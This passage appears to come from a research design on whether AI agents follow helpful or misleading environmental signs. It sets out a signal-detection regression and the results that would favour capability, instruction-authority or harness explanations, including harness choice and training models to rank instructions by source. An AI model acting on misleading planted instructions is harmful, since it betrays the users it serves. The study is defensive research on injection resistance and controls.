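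In the full study, the researchers could analyse helpful and misleading signs together in a regression instead of calculating *d′* model by model. The regression would use *z* in place of the logit and include a variable set to +½ for helpful signs and −½ for misleading ones. The coefficient of that variable is *d′*, and the constant is −*c*. The researchers could then add legibility or the harness, each with its own interaction with the kind of sign, to test whether it changes a model's discrimination, its willingness or both.

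### Results that would favour each explanation

If β<sub>L</sub> and β<sub>P</sub> were positive across model families, that would favour the capability explanation, especially if the same model also followed both kinds of sign more often when the lettering was larger. Several models from different families that read every sign perfectly but still followed few misleading ones would refute this explanation, though one such model would not.

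The authority explanation predicts a wide spread in the regression's family and model terms. Other causes could also produce that spread, so the training experiment would be stronger evidence. Copies trained to rank instructions by their source should have a higher *d′*. If their criterion rose but *d′* did not, the training would only have made them less willing to follow signs.

If the system explanation is right, γ or the spread of *v* should be large compared with the spread between models. This comparison depends on which harnesses the researchers choose. They could make almost any model look safe by including a harness that permits no dangerous action, or make the harness look unimportant by choosing two that are nearly the same. They should choose harnesses that developers use and that permit the same range of actions, and first check that agents in each one can finish the user's task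 and still heed a padlocked door.
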